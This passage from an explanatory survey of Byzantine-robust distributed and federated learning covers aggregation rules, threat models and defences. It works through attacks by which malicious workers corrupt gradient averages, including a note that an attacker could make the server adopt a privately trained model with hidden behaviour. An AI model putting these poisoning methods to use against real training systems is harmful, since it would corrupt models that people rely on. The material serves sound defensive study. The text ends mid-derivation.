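The proof requires n to be greater than 2f + 2 and the honest estimates to be accurate enough. For ten workers, two of them Byzantine, the typical distance between an honest estimate and the true gradient must be less than a sixth of the gradient's length. The server's update then points, on average, in a direction that lowers the loss. Blanchard and colleagues show that training eventually reaches a region where the gradient is small, though not necessarily a minimum. The noise in the honest estimates does not shrink with the gradient, so harmful estimates from Byzantine workers become harder to distinguish from honest ones.

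Two months later, Chen, Su and Xu gave a different solution for workers that each keep a fixed share of the data. They had federated learning in mind, where the workers can be phones that an attacker reprograms. The server divides the workers into groups, averages the gradients within each group, and takes the geometric median of the group averages. With twelve workers, two of them Byzantine, the server might form six pairs. The Byzantine workers can corrupt at most two pairs, so at least four contain only honest workers. Averaging within groups first reduces the noise in the gradients, so no worker needs enough data to estimate the model alone.

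For losses that curve upwards in every direction from a single minimum, Chen and colleagues prove that the parameters approach the right values exponentially fast, down to an error of the order of √(fd/N), where f is the number of Byzantine workers and N is the total number of examples. Without Byzantine workers, the best possible error is of the order of √(d/N). Tolerating f Byzantine workers therefore increases the error by at most a factor of about √f, and they suspect that a better algorithm or analysis could lower this factor.

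In July 2017, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, in *Brief Announcement*, called Krum "the first provably Byzantine-tolerant aggregation rule" for distributed stochastic gradient descent. This narrow claim looks fair. Feng and colleagues had already proved that a robust rule can tolerate arbitrary failures of whole machines, but their rule combined finished estimates rather than gradients. Su and Vaidya already had a gradient method that tolerates Byzantine faults, but it worked for only one parameter. Blanchard and colleagues call Su and Vaidya's work "an important step" but do not cite Feng and colleagues.

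Chen and colleagues report that they learned of Krum while preparing their own paper. They note that Krum's proof gives neither the speed of convergence nor the size of the final error, and they supply both. Blanchard and colleagues' result, however, does not require a convex loss, which neural networks lack. Chen and colleagues' paper is also linked to the older research on agreement through its coauthor Lili Su, who had written the 2015 paper with Vaidya. Vaidya had written the 2013 paper with Garg.

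### What a trusted server changes

Both 2017 papers assume a server that always works correctly. Each worker sends its vector only to that server, so a Byzantine worker cannot send different vectors to different recipients. The server then sends the same model to every worker. Condition A therefore holds automatically, and only condition B is difficult to meet.

The tolerable share of Byzantine participants rises from under a third to under a half because the workers all report to a single trusted server. Without signatures, the generals' problem requires 3f + 1 participants to tolerate f Byzantine ones, because the participants must agree even though they may receive conflicting messages. Here the honest workers only have to outnumber the Byzantine ones, since the server could not tell two groups of equal size apart. Signatures also raised the tolerable share in the generals' problem.

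| Work | Values to combine | Trusted server | Requirement | Most Byzantine participants among 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaidya and Garg, synchronous | vectors of 3 numbers | no | n ≥ 4f + 1 | 24 |
| Vaidya and Garg, synchronous | vectors of 1,000 numbers | no | n ≥ 1,001f + 1 | 0 |
| Su and Vaidya | costs that depend on 1 number | no | n > 3f | 33 |
| Blanchard and colleagues | gradients of any length | yes | n > 2f + 2 | 48 |
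| Chen and colleagues | gradients of any length | yes | n > 2f | 49 |

The requirement stopped depending on the dimension of the vectors because the definition of a bad result also changed, not because of the server. Vaidya and Garg reject any vector outside the convex hull of the honest ones, but gradient descent only needs a vector close to the true gradient. In their example with three honest vectors, the honest average is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The rejected vector, (1/6, 1/6, 1/6), is about 0.29 from that average, while each honest vector is about 0.41 away. The rejected vector would therefore be a better gradient estimate than any single honest one.

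Judging results by distance makes sense because honest workers with similar data estimate the same gradient, so their vectors cluster around it. The generals' problem does not assume that honest participants' values cluster in this way. The number of coordinates, d, still matters, but now it affects accuracy. If every coordinate is equally noisy, the typical distance between an honest estimate and the true gradient grows with √d, which makes Blanchard and colleagues' accuracy condition harder to meet for larger models.

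### When the server may be Byzantine

A Byzantine server could write any values into the model. Blanchard and colleagues suggest in a footnote that state machine replication could protect the server, although they had rejected it for the workers. The two positions are compatible because replicating the server does not require repeating the workers' gradient computations. But with several servers, a Byzantine worker can again send each one a different vector. The servers' models may then drift apart, as the clocks in the SIFT aircraft computer did.

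El Mhamdi and colleagues note that full replication would also take several rounds of communication per training step, which is slow when each message is as large as the model. They describe GuanYu, from 2019, as the only earlier system that tolerated both Byzantine servers and Byzantine workers. In GuanYu, each worker collects models from a majority of the servers and takes a median. The system allows unlimited message delays but needs three rounds of communication per step instead of the usual two.

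Their own system, LiuBei, assumes that messages arrive within a known time and lets each worker download the model from a single server. The worker then checks whether the gradient's rate of change as the model moves is consistent with earlier values, and whether the downloaded model is close to the worker's own prediction of it. If either check fails, the worker tries another server. The servers periodically exchange their models and combine them with a robust rule, which keeps the honest servers' models close together.

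LiuBei needs at least 2f + 1 workers to tolerate f Byzantine workers, and at least 3g + 1 servers to tolerate g Byzantine servers. The server requirement matches the generals' bound, but for a different reason. El Mhamdi and colleagues explain that with fewer servers, the Byzantine ones could manipulate the history that the first check relies on. 2g + 1 servers would be enough if every worker contacted all of them in every round, but LiuBei uses more servers to reduce communication. In their tests, LiuBei lost about 5% in accuracy compared with ordinary training in TensorFlow, a common machine-learning framework, and took about 24% longer to converge.

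*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with no server. Small committees of participants, arranged in a tree, do the server's work, computing on encoded values so that nobody sees anyone else's update. For each parameter, the committees approximate the median by counting how many participants have a value no greater than some number p, raising or lowering p according to the count, and repeating. Locating a median between −1 and 1 to within 0.001 takes 11 rounds. A Byzantine participant can lie in every round, but each participant's answer must be 0 or 1, so each lie changes the count by at most one.

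Without a server, the participants again have to reach Byzantine agreement, but only once, at the start, when they agree on a random string that determines the committees for all later rounds. A committee's calculations are safe only if fewer than a third of its members are Byzantine. Giskard requires fewer than a quarter of all participants to be Byzantine, both to make it very likely that every committee meets this condition and to allow a faster method of multiplying encoded values.

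Touat and colleagues tested the system with up to a million participants, and the busiest participant had to send and receive nearly a thousand times less data than in the closest competing system. Their guarantee assumes the attacker chooses which participants to corrupt before the protocol begins. An attacker who could wait until the committees were known could defeat one committee's protection by corrupting only a few of its members.

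## Why can one worker make the average equal any vector?

An average is a sum divided by a fixed number, and every worker contributes one term to the sum. A worker that knows the other terms can choose its own to produce any total. If four workers report numbers that add up to 8, a fifth can make the average of all five equal 100 by reporting 492. Blanchard and colleagues prove the general version for vectors in Lemma 1 of their March 2017 paper.

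### Lemma 1

Suppose the server's aggregation rule is a weighted sum,

F(V₁, …, Vₙ) = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ,

where the weights λ₁, …, λₙ are fixed numbers other than zero. Let U be any vector with as many entries as the model has parameters. According to Lemma 1, a single Byzantine worker can make F equal U every time, and can therefore prevent training from converging.

To prove this, we number the workers so that the Byzantine one is worker n, and we write H for the weighted sum of the other workers' messages, λ₁V₁ + … + λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁.

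1. The Byzantine worker sends Vₙ = U/λₙ − H/λₙ.
2. The server multiplies this message by its weight λₙ, which gives U − H.
3. The server adds the other workers' terms, which gives H + U − H = U.

The proof needs only one condition, that λₙ is not zero, because step 1 divides by it. The number of parameters, the noise in the gradients and the shape of the loss play no part. In the plain average every weight is 1/n, so the message becomes

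Vₙ = nU − (V₁ + … + Vₙ₋₁).

The Byzantine worker must know the sum of the other messages to compute its own message exactly, and Blanchard and colleagues assume it does. If it can only estimate that sum, the average differs from U by the estimation error divided by n.

Take five workers and a model with two parameters. The four honest workers send (1, 2), (1.2, 1.8), (0.8, 2.2) and (1, 2), which add up to (4, 8) and average (1, 2). To turn the average into (−1, −2), the fifth worker sends

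5 × (−1, −2) − (4, 8) = (−9, −18).

The five messages now add up to (−5, −10), so their average is (−1, −2), the negative of the honest average. When the server subtracts this vector, times the learning rate, from the parameters, it takes a step of the usual length in the direction that raises the loss.

Blanchard and colleagues call an aggregation rule Byzantine-resilient only if the scalar product of its expected output and the true gradient g is at least (1 − sin α)‖g‖², for some fixed angle α below 90 degrees. This bound is positive whenever g is nonzero. If g is (1, 2) and the average is (−1, −2), the product is (−1) × 1 + (−2) × 2 = −5, so the average fails the test.

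The corrupted numbers can come from different workers. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, consider errors that can corrupt any entry of any message, for example in transit. They prove that averaging is not resilient to such errors either. One false value might replace the first entry of worker 5's gradient, and another the second entry of worker 2's. The average treats each entry separately, so one false value per entry is enough to determine the whole vector.

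### Moving the model to a chosen point

Control over the average also gives control over the model. The server updates the parameters by xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γU, where γ is the learning rate. To make the new parameters equal some chosen vector z, the Byzantine worker solves this equation for U:

U = (xₜ − z)/γ.

Suppose the model in the example is at xₜ = (0, 0), the learning rate is 0.1, and the target is z = (3, −1). The average must then be (−3, 1)/0.1 = (−30, 10), and the Byzantine worker sends

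5 × (−30, 10) − (4, 8) = (−154, 42).

The server averages the five messages, gets (−30, 10), and moves the model to (0, 0) − 0.1 × (−30, 10) = (3, −1).

A smaller learning rate does not prevent this, but it means the worker must send a larger vector. With γ = 0.001, the worker would have to send (−15,004, 4,992). In FedAvg, the federated algorithm in which phones return whole models, the attack does not depend on the learning rate. If the server takes a plain average of n models, a Byzantine phone can make the result equal z by sending nz minus the sum of the other models.

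An attacker can choose any setting of the parameters as the target, so it can do more than stop the model from learning. It could privately train a model of the same architecture with some hidden behaviour, then have the server adopt it in a single round.

### How large the false message must be

The Byzantine vectors in these examples are much longer than the honest ones. The necessary length is easiest to calculate when all n − 1 honest workers send the same gradient g. If the one Byzantine worker sends b, the average is ((n − 1)g + b)/n.

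To stall training, the worker makes this average zero by sending b = −(n − 1)g. The honest gradients then cancel out completely and the model stays where it is. A longer message in the same direction makes the average point backwards. To turn it into −g, the exact reverse, the worker needs

b = −ng − (n − 1)g = −(2n − 1)g.

For five workers this is −9g, which matches the message (−9, −18) above.

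Byzantine workers that collude can share the change they make to the average. If f of them each send b and the other n − f workers send g, the average is ((n − f)g + fb)/n. They can stall training by each sending −((n − f)/f)g, which makes the average zero, or reverse it by each sending −((2n − f)/f)g, which makes the average −g.

| Workers | Byzantine workers | Message from each to stall training | Message from each to reverse it |
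|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | −4g | −9g |
| 100 | 1 | −99g | −199g |
| 100 | 10 | −9g | −19g |
| 6,500 | 1 | −6,499g | −12,999g |
| 6,500 | 65 | −99g | −199g |
| 30 | 10 | −2g | −5g |
| 30 | 15 | −g | −3g |

How long a message each Byzantine worker needs to stall training depends only on the Byzantine share of the workers. In a cohort of 6,500 phones, the number Google's older keyboard system used, a lone Byzantine phone has to send an enormous vector, which a server could easily notice if it looked at individual messages. But if a third of the workers are Byzantine, they can stall training by each sending a message only twice as long as an honest one. Their messages don't have to be identical, because only their sum affects the average.

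When the gradients are noisy, a false message is also less conspicuous than these multiples suggest. In the earlier example of noisy workers, the true gradient was 2, but each worker returned either −1 or 5. With three such workers, a fourth would cancel them on average by sending −6, which is three times the size of the true gradient but not much larger than an honest 5. Lemma 1 allows messages of any length, so it does not show whether the server could use this difference by limiting message length.

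### Weights, random subsets and clipping

Lemma 1 still applies if the server gives smaller weights to workers it trusts less, since the weights need not be equal. Suppose the server in the example gives the fifth worker a weight of 0.02 instead of 0.2, and the other four 0.245 each. The fifth worker can still make the result (−1, −2) by sending (−99, −198). It must send a vector eleven times as long as before, but it can still produce any result. In federated learning, the server often weights phones by their number of examples. If it relies on each phone to report that number, a Byzantine phone can exaggerate it to get a larger weight, so that a shorter vector is enough.

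Giving the Byzantine worker a weight of zero would work, but Blanchard and colleagues point out that the server would first have to identify that worker. Chen and colleagues make this harder by letting the set of Byzantine workers change from round to round. The lemma no longer applies if the server calculates the weights from the messages, because the result is not a fixed weighted sum. Krum, for example, gives one vector a weight of one and the others zero, but it selects that vector based on the distances between the vectors.

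Chen and colleagues say that averaging a random subset of the gradients doesn't help either, because they assume that the Byzantine workers also know the server's random choices. Without that knowledge, a Byzantine worker would have no influence in the rounds that left it out. But if the server averaged half the workers each time, it would still include that worker in about half the rounds.

Another common precaution is to clip the averaged gradient. If the average is longer than a set limit, the server shortens it to that limit without changing its direction. Clipping doesn't stop the first attack in the example, which reverses the honest average from (1, 2) to (−1, −2). Both vectors have length of about 2.24, so any limit that leaves the honest average unchanged also leaves its reverse unchanged.

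Clipping the average slows the attack that moves the model to (3, −1). With a limit of 2.24 and a learning rate of 0.1, the model can move only about 0.224 per round, and the target is 3.16 away. The Byzantine worker can still choose the direction each time, so it gets the model there in 15 rounds instead of one. In general, a Byzantine worker that controls the average can obtain any result that a later processing step can produce. Clipping each worker's message before the server averages the messages instead limits what a worker can add to the sum.

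Blanchard and colleagues consider a rule in which the server, instead of averaging the received vectors, selects the one with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. This rule tolerates one Byzantine worker but not two, because the selected vector is always the one closest to the average. One Byzantine worker can move the average, and the other can send a vector equal to the new average, which the server then selects.

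In the example, a sixth worker could send (−1, −2) while the fifth still sends (−9, −18). The average of all six vectors is then (−1, −2). The server selects (−1, −2) because its total squared distance to the other vectors is about 400, compared with about 520 for an honest worker's (1, 2). Krum avoids this by adding up only the squared distances from each vector to its nearest neighbours.

### The breakdown point of the mean and the median

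Statisticians had studied the same weakness of the average since the 1960s, though mostly out of concern about mistakes in data rather than attackers. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, lists wrong decimal points and copying errors among the usual causes, and judges that 5–10% of values in a typical data set are wrong.

One of Hampel's examples compares two sleeping drugs using ten measurements. Nine of them lie between 0 and 2.4, and the largest is 4.6. The mean of all ten is 1.58 and the median is 1.3. If someone misplaced the decimal point in the largest value and wrote 46, the mean would rise to 5.72, while the median would stay at 1.3.

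The breakdown point measures this difference. Frank Hampel introduced the idea in his 1968 doctoral thesis and published the definition in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (1971). In *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005), he credits the statistician Joseph Hodges's earlier work on the "tolerance of extreme values" as the inspiration.

Hampel's definition applies as the number of inputs grows without limit. In 1983, David Donoho and Peter Huber gave the standard version for a fixed number of inputs, n. Their version is k/n, where k is the smallest number of inputs that someone would have to change to move the estimate arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather (2005) report in *Breakdown and Groups* that this is 1/n for the mean and about 1/2 for the median.

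Some authors put the breakdown point of the mean at zero, which is consistent with the value 1/n given here. 1/n approaches zero as the number of inputs grows, and some authors define the breakdown point as the largest fraction of bad inputs that an estimate can withstand, instead of the smallest fraction that ruins it. *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), a set of MIT course notes, uses the largest-fraction definition, so the mean's breakdown point is exactly zero for any n. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) uses the smallest-fraction definition and gives 1/K for the average of K workers' updates.

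The median does better because it depends on the order of the values, not on how far away the extreme ones are. In the five-worker example, the first entries in order are −9, 0.8, 1, 1 and 1.2, with a median of 1. The second entries are −18, 1.8, 2, 2 and 2.2, with a median of 2. Taking the median of each entry gives (1, 2), which is the average of the honest workers' vectors. The result would be the same if the Byzantine worker sent (−9,000, −18,000).

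If adding the same amount to every input raises an estimate by that amount, as it does for the mean and the median, the estimate cannot have a breakdown point above one half. The proof in the MIT notes considers what happens when someone changes half of the data. Suppose someone adds a million to five of ten values. The resulting list could be the original list with five bad values, or a list in which all ten values were a million higher, with five bad values that are a million too low. An estimate that withstood five bad values would have to stay near the original result in the first case and near a million more in the second, which is impossible because the ten numbers are the same in both cases.

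The server faces the same limit when half of the workers are Byzantine. According to Davies and Gather, the geometric median, which Chen and colleagues use, reaches this limit of one half for vectors. Without the condition, a higher breakdown point would be easy to achieve. An estimate that is always zero never breaks down, but it ignores the data, and a server using it would never update the model.

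A high breakdown point guarantees only that the error stays finite. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, use a finer measure, the robustness coefficient. It is the largest ratio, over all possible inputs, of the squared distance between the server's result and the honest average to the variance of the honest vectors. In the five-worker example, the honest vectors have a variance of 0.04 and the Byzantine worker moves the average by a squared distance of 20, so the ratio is 500. The worker can make this ratio arbitrarily large, so the average has an infinite robustness coefficient.

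Bareilles and colleagues show that a rule can have a finite coefficient only if n is greater than 2f, and that the coefficient is then at least f/(n − 2f). This minimum is 1/3 with one Byzantine worker among five, 0.97 with 33 among 100, and 24.5 with 49 among 100. Even the best rule therefore leaves some error in the worst case, and that error grows rapidly as the Byzantine share approaches one half.

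### From one estimate to a whole training run

For a single average, Lemma 1 adds little to this older work. In 1973, Hampel discussed the trimmed mean, which discards a fixed share of the values at each end before averaging. If one end has more outliers than the rule discards, he wrote, they "can enforce any value of the estimate whatsoever". The plain average discards nothing, so one outlier is enough to do this. Feng and colleagues had also applied the idea to machines that each send one finished estimate.

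Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues presented the result in *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017) at NIPS, a machine-learning conference. One reviewer wrote that, given the paper's definition of resilience, the failure of weighted sums is "straightforward to see".

The lemma's contribution was to apply the known fact to an average that the server recomputes every round. Repetition matters because gradient descent can correct a single error. Suppose five workers train the one-parameter model with the loss (x − 3)² and a learning rate of 0.1. Each round in which all five workers are honest reduces the distance to the minimum at x = 3 by a fifth. If a Byzantine worker moves the model to x = 103 and then behaves correctly, the model is back within 1 of the minimum after 21 rounds.

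But if the worker keeps sending false messages, it can prevent the model from ever recovering. At x = 103 each honest gradient is 200, so the Byzantine worker can hold the model there by sending −800 in every round. It can also move the model along any path it chooses, because the lemma applies in every round, wherever the model is and whatever the honest workers send.

*Online Robust Mean Estimation* (2023) warns that one device can ruin an entire training process in a single iteration. This can happen with a neural network, whose loss can have many separate valleys, because the honest gradients may not lead the model back to the valley it came from. A single false message in the last round is also enough, because no honest round follows to correct it. The warning is too strong for a simple loss like this one, with a single minimum, when plenty of rounds are left.

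Repetition also makes training harder to analyse than a single estimate. A false message changes the model from which the honest workers compute their next gradients, so their later messages depend on earlier false ones in a way nobody can specify in advance. In Chen and colleagues' setting, the workers also reuse the same data in every round, so a Byzantine worker that knows the data could steer the model towards parameters at which the honest gradients are unusually inaccurate. Chen and colleagues call this dependence a key challenge for their proof. They address it by showing that the output of their robust rule stays close to the true gradient at all the relevant parameter values at once, including any the Byzantine workers steer the model to.

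Replacing the average with a robust rule removes the complete control that Lemma 1 describes, but Byzantine workers can still slightly influence every round. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) explains that they can avoid standing out by keeping their messages within the noise expected from honest gradients. *Online Robust Mean Estimation* points out that if the server judges each round separately, Byzantine workers can push in the same direction every time, so errors too small to matter in one round accumulate over training.

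## What is a Byzantine adversary assumed to know and do?

The attack in Lemma 1 is exact only if the Byzantine worker knows the sum of the other workers' messages. Most research grants Byzantine workers this knowledge and more. Researchers usually assume that a single attacker, the adversary, controls all the Byzantine workers, and they define a threat model that states what it knows and what it can and cannot do. The adversary needs only a small part of its powers to defeat a plain average. The rest matter for the rules that replace the average, because their designers want to prove that training works whatever the adversary does.

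### What the adversary knows

Blanchard and colleagues assume the Byzantine workers have full knowledge of the system, including the aggregation rule and the vectors the other workers send in the same round. Chen and colleagues assume they know the number of workers, every training example on every machine, the programs the workers and the server run, and the random numbers the server generates. El Mhamdi and colleagues add unlimited computing power and arbitrarily fast private connections between the Byzantine machines. Such an adversary is usually called omniscient.

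In *A Simplified Convergence Theory for Byzantine Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Roberts and Smyth (2022) let a Byzantine message be any function of the current round's correct gradients, the current model, the learning rate and any earlier information. Even an omniscient adversary cannot foresee random samples that honest workers have not yet drawn. In Chen and colleagues' version, however, workers reuse the same examples, so the adversary can calculate the honest gradients for any model in advance.

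### How the definition expresses this

Blanchard and colleagues include these powers in their definition of resilience by letting the Byzantine vectors B₁, …, B_f be any random vectors, "possibly dependent on" the honest ones. The honest vectors are independent random vectors whose expected value is the true gradient. The aggregation rule must give an acceptable result for every choice of B₁, …, B_f, no matter which f of the n workers send them.

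The definition allows the Byzantine vectors to depend on the honest ones in any way, so it covers an adversary that reads the honest vectors before choosing its own. If the definition required independence, it would cover only faults unrelated to what the other workers send, such as a broken memory chip. The Byzantine vectors may also depend on one another, so the definition covers collusion.

Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, use this freedom to react in a proof. They study how much a trained model can change when a single training example changes. A model very sensitive to single examples may do worse on new data than on its training data. When the model has one parameter, their server averages the group of n − f messages with the smallest variance.

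Suppose there are nine workers, three of them Byzantine. Three honest workers send 1 and the other three send −1, so the honest average is 0. The Byzantine workers all send 2. The server averages the set of six messages with the smallest variance, which is the three 2s and the three 1s, and gets 1.5.

If one example changes so that one honest worker sends 0.99 instead of 1, the Byzantine workers see the difference and switch to an enormous number. The server discards their messages and averages the six honest ones, which gives about −0.002. Changing one example out of 600 has moved the update from 1.5 to almost zero, and the same thing happens in every later round. Byzantine workers that had to commit to their messages before training could not do this.

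### Which workers are Byzantine in each round

Threat models also differ on whether the adversary controls the same workers throughout training.

| | Blanchard and colleagues (2017) | Chen and colleagues (2017) | Boudou and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to the adversary | the aggregation rule and all honest vectors | all data, all programs, all gradients and the server's random numbers | everything the honest workers and the server send each other |
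| Collusion | yes | yes | yes |
| Byzantine workers | not specified, but the proof allows changes | may change every round | the same throughout |
| Limit on their number | n > 2f + 2 | n > 2f | n > 2f |

Suppose the server averages a random three of five messages, a form of the random-subset defence that Chen and colleagues reject. Workers 1 to 4 send 1, 2, 3 and 4, and worker 5 is Byzantine and wants the average to be −10. If it knows the server's random numbers, and so knows that workers 1 and 4 have been drawn along with it, it sends −35, because (1 + 4 − 35)/3 = −10. If it does not know who else has been drawn, −35 still produces an average between −10.7 and −9.3, so knowing the random numbers makes little difference here.

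Keeping the draw secret therefore makes the attack only slightly less accurate, though the server still leaves out worker 5 in two of every five rounds on average. Chen and colleagues' adversary can avoid being left out if it learns the draw in time, by switching to a worker that the server is about to use.

An adversary that can change which workers it controls every round also limits what any defence can achieve. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) prove a limit for algorithms that treat the workers as interchangeable in each round, as the median and Krum do. On some problems, small errors hidden in the noise leave these algorithms with a lasting error proportional to the Byzantine share times the variance of the honest gradients. A server can do better by tracking each worker over time, because a persistent bias then stands out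 from random noise. But if the Byzantine workers may change every round, the server cannot use a worker's past messages to judge its next one, and the same limit applies to every algorithm.

This does not contradict the two proofs from 2017, because neither guarantees that the error disappears completely. But it leads Karimireddy and colleagues to assume a fixed set of Byzantine workers, as most research does. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* argues that a fixed set is unrealistic when faults come and go or when phones join and leave. With its method, the set can change on the order of √T times over T rounds, or roughly 100 times in 10,000 rounds, with almost no effect on how fast the error shrinks in the long run. Beyond that, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of changes.

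### Why collusion is a separate power

A Byzantine worker that knows every honest message may still not know what the other Byzantine workers will send. This matters for the rule, described earlier, that selects the received vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. That rule always selects the vector closest to the average (barycentre) of all n received vectors, Byzantine ones included, because the total for any vector u is a fixed amount plus n times the squared distance from u to that average.

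Suppose four honest workers send the numbers 7, 9, 11 and 13, which average 10. The table compares the total squared distance for 7 with the lowest total that a Byzantine message can have.

| Byzantine messages | Average of all messages | Total for 7 | Lowest Byzantine total | Server selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | −192 | 1,014,105 | 4,080,420 | 7 |
| −1,000 and −1,000 | −327 | 2,028,154 | 4,080,420 | 7 |
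| −1,000 and −192 | −192 | 1,053,706 | 816,100 | −192 |

In the first row, a lone Byzantine worker moves the average far from 10. But with five workers, the average moves only a fifth of the way towards the Byzantine message, so that message is four times as far from the new average as 10 is. The server selects 7, the lowest honest value. The Byzantine worker can get its own number selected only if it is between 9 and 11, and a number in that range does little harm.

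In the second row, two Byzantine workers know all the honest messages but do not coordinate, and each sends −1,000. The server still selects 7.

In the third row they collude. One sends −1,000 to pull the average away, and the other sends −192, which equals the average of all six messages, so the server selects it.

The two workers can produce any other result in the same way. To make the server select −10, the second worker sends −10 and the first sends −90, which makes the average of all six −10. The selected message is then no larger in magnitude than some of the honest ones. With more than two Byzantine workers, all but one can share in moving the average.

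This attack requires the workers to coordinate within a single round. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, also describes looser collusion, in which workers from earlier rounds help workers in later rounds plan their attacks. Byzantine threat models normally allow both.

### What the adversary cannot do

In most versions the adversary cannot corrupt the server, although El Mhamdi and colleagues drop this assumption. It also cannot change an honest worker's message on the way to the server, partly because a worker whose messages are changed counts as one of the f Byzantine workers. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) includes attackers who control only the connection between a worker and the server. The analysis is the same whether the worker or its connection is at fault, because the server receives false vectors either way. Similarly, Chen and colleagues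 assume that Byzantine workers can misreport their stored data but not alter them, yet the proof still works if the data on up to f machines are corrupt.

The most important restriction is that the adversary controls at most f workers. This limit offers little protection if one attacker can join under many names, called a Sybil attack. El Mhamdi and colleagues rule out Sybil attacks by assuming that honest machines can verify who sent each message. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, perhaps with identification.

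Limiting the share of attackers is easy in a data centre but harder with phones. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, assume that attackers can get past account checks, either by creating accounts or by taking over honest ones. They conclude that a fixed limit on the share of attackers is unrealistic.

*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested what happens when Sybils exceed the limit. In simulated training across hospitals, three robust rules all failed when Sybils made up 50% or 60% of participants. When a rule selected the Sybils' own vector, the model scored 0.418 on average, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect predictions score 1.

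### Why theorists assume the worst

A proof that covers every possible Byzantine message also covers bad messages with non-malicious causes. A crashed worker sends nothing, a stalled one may send an old gradient, and one with mislabelled data sends a misleading gradient. The NIPS version of Blanchard and colleagues' paper lists software bugs, network delays and biased local data alongside attackers. For a similar reason, the designers of the SIFT aircraft computer had decided to assume nothing about how a unit might fail.

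*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* points out that a defence that works against an adversary that sees the model and sends arbitrary updates would also stop a weaker one, such as an adversary that cannot see the model or one that can corrupt only training data.

The alternative is to design a defence around expected attacks. Fung and colleagues' FoolsGold needs no limit on the number of attackers. It assumes that Sybils with a common goal send more similar updates than honest workers do, and gives less weight to workers whose updates resemble one another. The hospital study also tested a similarity-based defence. When the Sybils sent identical updates, the defence gave them zero weight and the model scored 0.888, even with 60% Sybils. Then each Sybil added its own random noise, which made the Sybils' updates less similar to one another than the honest hospitals' updates were.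 An attacker that knows about the defence can choose enough noise to defeat it. The same attack did not affect the robust rules as long as the Sybils were a minority.

*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) describes a similar failure. A defence called centred clipping had resisted two of the best-known attacks, but the paper shows that redesigned versions of them succeed against it. Resisting existing attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence is safe if later attackers can study it.

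A defence with a worst-case proof can still fail, because the proof depends on other assumptions and guarantees only what it states. In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) accept the earlier theorems but show that Byzantine workers can still make the output of the median or Krum point in the wrong direction. Near a minimum the true gradient is short, so the output can be close to it and still point the other way. *A Little Is Enough* defeats several defences that were claimed to resist omniscient attackers, using an attacker that sees only the data of the workers it controls. Granting the adversary more knowledge does not help if the proof's assumptions about the honest gradients are too strong to hold in practice.

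### What the assumption costs

A server that defends against Byzantine workers may perform badly when all its workers are honest. Karimireddy and colleagues give an example in which the honest gradients follow a skewed distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26. A server that uses the median will be wrong by about 0.24 however many workers it has, even if all are honest. In another example, half the training images show one digit, a quarter show a second, and so on. The median, the geometric median and Krum all favour gradients from the two most common digits, so the model learns to recognise only those two of the ten.

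The assumption can also exaggerate the danger. The federated-learning survey notes that when a server samples a few thousand phones from hundreds of millions, it is unlikely to pick the same phone twice. An attacker with one phone may therefore have only one chance to interfere, whereas the standard model allows f Byzantine workers in every round. The survey also suggests that the model may overstate the power of attackers who can corrupt only data, and that a rule designed against such attackers might work better.

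Many robust rules also need a value for f, which the server rarely knows. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, analyse what happens when the estimate is wrong. If it is too low, the error can be arbitrarily large. Suppose two of ten workers are Byzantine and each sends a million, but the server assumes only one is Byzantine. A trimmed mean then discards only the highest and lowest values and averages the other eight, which still include one of the millions, so the result is wrong by about 125,000.

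Overestimating the number of Byzantine workers is safer but reduces accuracy. The robustness coefficient introduced earlier is the worst-case ratio of the squared error of the server's result to the variance of the honest vectors. Chen, Zhang and Huang prove that if a rule can withstand f̂ Byzantine workers and f are actually present, its coefficient is at least f̂/(n − f − f̂). The table gives this minimum for 100 workers.

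| Number the rule can withstand | Minimum with no Byzantine workers | Minimum with 10 Byzantine workers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 49 | 0.96 | 1.20 |

With no Byzantine workers, the plain average has a coefficient of zero because it equals the honest average. A rule that can withstand 49 Byzantine workers out of 100 may be almost as far from the honest average as a typical honest vector is, which would cancel the benefit of having 100 workers. This is a worst case, and the error on ordinary data may be much smaller.

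*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) nevertheless suggests setting the estimated number of Byzantine workers to the largest number a rule can withstand, since underestimating can make training diverge. Chen, Zhang and Huang recommend keeping any overestimate as small as possible, which requires some idea of the true number. Chen, Su and Xu (2017) propose estimating it from records of past failures. That is reasonable for hardware that breaks down at a steady rate, but such records are little help in predicting the behavior of an attacker who has not yet acted.

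## How much must an attacker know to defeat an average?

Lemma 1 shows that a Byzantine worker can control the average exactly, but only if it knows the sum of the honest messages. A compromised phone normally sees only its own data and the models the server sends it. However, an attacker needs almost no knowledge to stop training from converging, and little more to steer the model roughly to a chosen point. It needs omniscience only to steer the model exactly.

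### Attacking blind

Let ḡ be the average of the n − 1 honest vectors. An omniscient worker makes the overall average equal U by sending nU − (n − 1)ḡ. A worker that knows nothing about ḡ can drop the second term and send nU. The average is then

(nU + (n − 1)ḡ)/n = U + ((n − 1)/n)ḡ.

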